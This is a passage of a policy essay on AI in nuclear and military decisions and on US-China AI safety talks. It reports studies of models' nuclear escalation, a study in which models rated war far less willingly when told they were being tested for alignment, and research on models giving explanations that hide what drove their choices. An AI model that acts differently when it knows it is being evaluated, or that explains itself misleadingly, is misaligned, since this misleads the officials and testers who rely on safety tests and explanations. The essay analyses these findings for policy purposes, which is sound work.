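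GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the increase. The result still suggests that an AI adviser that seems restrained in ordinary use could behave very differently in the last hours of a crisis.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found less nuclear use. It gave 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they threatened to do so in 8% to 22% of answers. These models answered single multiple-choice questions and never had to deal with an opponent's response. Payne also counted whole games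 rather than individual answers, so a single nuclear move was enough for a game to count as nuclear use. The two results can both be right, but a real crisis is more like Payne's long games.

Jensen and colleagues found less support for objectivity when they changed the country the model was advising. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, and China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first often appeared in the models' answers. The models were also inconsistent, which is harder to excuse. When asked the same crisis question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others.

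Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios gave high or low values for the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. The average rating was about 21, but it fell to 7 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. All 20 models gave lower ratings on average with the added sentence.

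The factors that influenced the models' choices changed too. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. There was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths. The sentence was unusually blunt, and real tests may give subtler clues. But if an official bought such a system after a reassuring safety test, it might give different advice in a real crisis.

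In 2018 Kissinger expected AI to be unable to explain its decisions. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, so in one sense he was wrong. But Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models gave explanations that left out what had influenced their choices. A fluent explanation could make an official more confident without revealing the real reasons for the machine's choice.

None of these experiments shows that people would do better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons with human decisions in realistic simulations are still rare. Payne cites one from 2024, by Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. For now there is little reason to think that language models are the impartial advisers hoped for in the essay, though a future system might be built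 and trained quite differently.

### In the loop and on the loop

Schmidt has since become more specific about where people should stay in charge. He told Gardels in 2026 that soldiers will increasingly be "on the loop", supervising a system and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of "in the loop", authorising each shot. He compares this to an officer delegating to subordinates. He also predicts an "asymmetry of restraint", in which a side whose drones wait for permission may lose to one whose drones don't, and he doubts that democracies could keep up such restraint for long. He cites poison gas in the First World War, which spread once one side had used it. Schmidt has invested in drones and would gain financially from the change he predicts.

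He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where he wants people to stay in the loop. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have committed to this in some form, according to Jensen and colleagues, and Biden and Xi affirmed it together in November 2024.

Schmidt's example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow in September 1983. The system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov was required to pass the alert up the chain, but he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Schmidt believes passing on the alert would almost certainly have triggered a retaliatory launch. That is difficult to know, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch.

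Distrusting the machine can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Unlike Petrov, who was right to doubt his system, the crew should have trusted theirs. Keeping a person in the loop is therefore useful only to the extent that the person can tell when to trust the machine.

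Kahn and colleagues tried to measure this. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify military targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets were better at judging when to follow the algorithm. Their training may explain this, but the experiment can't prove it. A 12-minute survey for a little course credit also doesn't reproduce the stress the Vincennes crew felt.

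More reliable machines may not reduce mistakes of this kind. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more of them when a system is almost always right than when its accuracy varies, presumably because they stop checking. This is a small-scale version of the crisis of overconfidence that the essay describes. Speed adds to the problem. In the war with Iran, the American targeting system Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

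Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. A president might personally authorise a strike from a list of options an algorithm drew up, without hearing of a more creative way out of the crisis. The nuclear states have also not agreed on what human control means in practice.

Schmidt's exception has another problem, which he partly acknowledges. He says that AI's speed is least useful with nuclear weapons, because a mistake could end civilisation. But he also expects AI to get better at finding hidden submarines and mobile launchers. A government that feared losing those weapons in a first strike would want to react faster, so the pressure that he expects to push people out of combat decisions would begin to apply to nuclear decisions too.

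### Who would govern

Kissinger and colleagues also ask whether states will remain in charge. They say the international order has held partly because of "the inherent equality of the players". That is an odd claim from Kissinger, whose early work was about a few great powers settling Europe's affairs without giving smaller ones much say. States have been equal in law far more than in strength. Still, the essay's argument depends only on the weaker claim that no single state has been able to dominate the rest.

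According to the essay, if governments keep control of the strongest AI, the result is likely to be either lasting domination by one power or a new balance among several. The essay doesn't explain what would determine which. It probably depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader's advances. If they can catch up within months, a balance could survive, but if each advance helps the leader make the next one faster, domination becomes more likely.

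Companies might instead take over. Governments promote their AI companies as national champions while claiming to protect citizens who distrust those companies, and the essay suggests that this position may become untenable. Companies could then form alliances, perform some functions of states and compete for users' loyalty instead of land. Coleman finds a similar argument in *Genesis* the book's most compelling, and asks whether such companies should count as partly sovereign.

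The essay does not explain how a company would resist a determined government. Data centres stand on some state's territory and need its electricity, and the state has the courts, the police and the army. Schmidt's drone ventures, White Stork and Swift Beat, have a more familiar kind of corporate power. They have influence in the war because Ukraine needs what they make, but Ukraine is still fighting the war itself. Companies could weaken governments considerably without replacing them.

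The remaining possibility is that power spreads out. If AI is freely available, small groups could acquire systems that are worse than the best but good enough to help them run and defend themselves. Some might organise around religion, since Christianity, Islam and Hinduism have each lasted longer and grown larger than any state. Open models have spread since then, which makes it more plausible that small groups could acquire capable systems. Schmidt warned in 2025 that these models could give anyone with a laptop the means to create serious cyberattacks or biological threats.

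But a group that can attack a power grid may not be able to run one. A group that wanted to replace the state would need food, hospitals and some way to settle disputes, and the essay doesn't explain how a downloaded model would supply them. The great religions have mostly existed alongside states or worked through them. It is easier to imagine open-source AI producing governments that struggle to protect their citizens than a world of independent digital tribes.

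## The case for restraint between the United States and China

If states do stay in charge, they would also have to agree on limits to AI. Kissinger and Allison argued for such limits in October 2023, drawing on the history of nuclear weapons. They knew of no better guide to how rivals might live with a dangerous invention, though they did not think AI and nuclear weapons were alike and warned that history "is not a cookbook".

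### What the superpowers learned

Their account begins in 1946, when President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a plan to put all atomic weapons under a new international authority. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected it outright. Three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and at their peak the two superpowers' arsenals held more than 60,000 nuclear weapons.

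Smaller agreements went better, even while each side was trying to get ahead. The two governments agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. They stopped testing bombs in the atmosphere to protect their own citizens from fallout. Each would be in danger if terrorists or rogue officers got hold of the other's weapons, so they told each other how they kept warheads secure. These steps required little trust, since each side only had to see that it would be safer itself.

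Kissinger and Allison think the most important shared interest was keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, 186 countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and only nine have them.

Nuclear arms control took a long time. The ban on atmospheric tests came 17 years after the Baruch Plan, and the first treaty limits on missiles came nine years after that. Before either was agreed, the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to nuclear war.

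Kissinger and Allison accept that AI leaves too little time for such slow negotiations. They wanted limits in place before countries built AI into their security systems and before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years. They name two other differences from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead the development of AI, and they compete so fiercely that they are bound to give national interests too little weight. AI is also digital, which makes it much harder to count than warheads.

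They concluded that Washington and Beijing had to act quickly, while no other country rivalled them in AI. The claim that these are the two leading powers still holds up fairly well. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still calling them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Non-proliferation now seems a weaker comparison, because the superpowers kept their bomb designs secret, while companies such as DeepSeek publish strong models for anyone to download, and no agreement between two governments can take those copies back.

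AI is hard to count, which also weakens their conclusion. They write that nuclear limits emerged where each side could check what the other was doing. If AI is much harder to check, their account suggests that limits on it will be harder to reach, and they don't explain how an agreement would overcome this problem.

### Has a great power ever held back?

Kissinger and Allison reject three bolder ideas: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for a global body to control it. They argue that all three would require leading states to give up some sovereignty. They write that "never in history" has a great power forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

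Kissinger's own career provides an awkward case. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Kissinger, his national security adviser, had overseen the policy review behind the decision. Nixon asked for nothing in return, although American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them internationally, followed in 1972.

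Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons is consistent with the claim if the claim is read narrowly, because the United States had already developed the weapons and so abandoned a technology rather than declining to develop one. The military could also do without them. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, germs were unpredictable on a battlefield, and cheap weapons of mass destruction would mostly have helped poorer enemies.

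The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Kissinger and Allison cite, is harder to dismiss. Both superpowers wanted missile defences and feared each other's. The treaty allowed research and a few defended sites, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Even so, two frightened rivals held back from deploying a technology that each thought could threaten its survival.

These cases make a total ban on AI look unlikely, because AI is useful for almost everything and no government has a substitute for it. They don't rule out a temporary pause, which would delay the technology without giving it up, or a ban on particular uses.

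Kissinger and Allison also wanted a world body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Baruch's authority would have owned the weapons, while the agency mostly inspects what states have agreed to let it see. But they don't say which kind of body Marcus had in mind, or what inspectors of AI would look at.

### The five proposals

The first proposal was for Biden and Xi to meet, which they did almost at once, on 15 November 2023, near San Francisco during the Asia-Pacific summit. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of AI.

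There is no good evidence that the essay caused this. Officials had been preparing the meeting for months, and AI safety was already a popular subject that autumn. Kissinger had seen Xi in Beijing in July, and he and Allison write that they had talked with scientists in both governments, so they may have had some influence.

They also wanted the leaders to create an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other scientists organised something similar without the leaders in October 2023, when they began the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing the next March, the participants proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Such a group can develop ideas that officials may later use, but it cannot commit either government.

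Within the United States, Kissinger and Allison asked for a national commission of respected former leaders to propose mandatory safeguards. The nearest equivalent in the following year was a House of Representatives task force, but its members were serving politicians. Kissinger and Allison also wanted companies to stress-test new models for extreme risks before release. Biden partly met this request on 30 October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The order did not require models to pass the tests before release, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in 2025.

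In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary on what the two countries should discuss next, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that they should return to this question. He wants them to talk about what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because a channel for reporting incidents only helps after something has gone wrong.

An international AI agency looks furthest from being created. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

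### The talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the pledge committed it to nothing new and was a larger step for China.

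Trump and Xi returned to the subject at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where they agreed to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) mentions in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. China's commerce ministry said the first of these took place during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next round was planned for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

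The White House said both sides had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese statements kept using "AI". More importantly, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to use the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, blamed a lack of time. People close to the Chinese negotiators had told it that the specific problems would have to wait until November. It wanted the two sides to define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

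It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent said that month that a dialogue in Shenzhen would let the two countries share methods for testing AI and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it doesn't mention a round of talks between officials. On 24 November, Caixin still described the next round only as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the round had taken place.

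Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account mentions only Xi's general remark about human control. Bessent himself spoke first of "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing a target, and then of "major military actions", which probably would not. As Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

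The political scientist Erica Lonergan doubts that any of this counts as arms control. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the September agreement does not slow AI development or change the balance of power between the two countries, and that it has no means of verification or enforcement. She calls such steps confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary arrangements that make rivals more transparent to each other and so make accidental escalation less likely.

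The most famous precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. A hotline needs no inspectors, but it works only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI channel could fail in the same way, especially if admitting an accident would reveal a secret military project.

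### The case for going further

In a 2026 paper, Ferguson argues for going beyond hotlines to détente through AI arms control, which would repeat the policy Kissinger followed with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The strongest evidence for this approach is that the Cold War agreements did not depend on friendship. In Moscow, Nixon signed the first limits on missiles while the United States and the Soviet Union were backing opposite sides in Vietnam.

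Talks can also help a government that does not intend to slow down. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks gave Washington a useful view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would learn about the United States too. In the earlier two-state example, each side holds back only if it expects the other to do so, and even rough information about a rival could make that expectation more reasonable.

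Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, tried to combine restraint with rivalry. He often argued that intense competition required intense diplomacy, and he worked on the 2024 nuclear pledge. In 2022 he had said that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

### Cheating, checking and chips

The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, argues that China would cheat on an AI agreement. This is a serious objection because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

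Inspectors could check some things about AI. The largest data centres use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, and governments can count advanced chips more easily than they can assess software. But satellite pictures cannot show whether a data centre is training a weapon or answering customers' questions. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model also suggests that limits on chips would gradually become less effective. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would be even harder to check, because inspectors would need to see some of a country's most secret systems.

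A state can sometimes keep to a limit safely even if its rival cheats. The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, although the Soviet Union kept making them, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches is similar, since a country that lets a machine decide mostly endangers itself. Stopping work on the strongest AI models is riskier, because a country that stopped might lose a great deal if its rival secretly carried on. It would therefore have good reason to insist on inspections first.

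Export controls are a separate problem. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the summit left the dispute unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the fragile détente. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and in the same interview called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

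He may be right that the two policies can coexist. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, including the years when Nixon and Brezhnev were signing treaties. But export controls make some agreements harder to reach. China is unlikely to let inspectors count its chips if the count would help Washington find and close gaps in the controls.

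### Schmidt's two positions

Schmidt has argued both for cooperating with China and for winning a military contest with it. He appeared with Allison at Harvard only months after he and Milley had published *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, in which they urged the United States to reorganise its forces around drones and AI and to buy new weapons much faster. In July 2025 his company Swift Beat agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones that year.

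These positions are compatible if the limits apply only to the most serious decisions, such as the nuclear ones that Schmidt would leave to people. Bessent's narrower wording makes roughly the same distinction.

The "asymmetry of restraint" that Schmidt predicts would make a promise to keep people in control weakest on the battlefield, where breaking it would bring the quickest advantage. An enemy could not easily check whether the promise was being kept, because the same drone can wait for permission one day and attack without it the next, after a software update that nobody outside can see. The argument also applies to the race for superintelligence, where a cautious country might fall behind a reckless one. Schmidt's answer there was MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage instead of promises.

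Critics questioned Schmidt's influence long before he sold drones. From 2018 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who later became president of Signal, argued that warnings about China helped such companies avoid regulation and win public money. In *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2021), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged the commission's assumption that America needed to dominate military AI to be safe.

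CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had kept investing in AI companies while he led the commission. A spokesperson said he had followed the disclosure rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken them. Following those rules does not settle Whittaker's question about whose interests the commission's advice served.

This criticism also applies to the 2023 essay, although Schmidt didn't write it. Kissinger and Allison chose his commission as the model for the one they wanted, and praised it for giving "impetus and direction" to the efforts of American military and intelligence agencies in the AI rivalry with China. A commission like that might design good safety tests, but Beijing would have little reason to see it as a step towards restraint.
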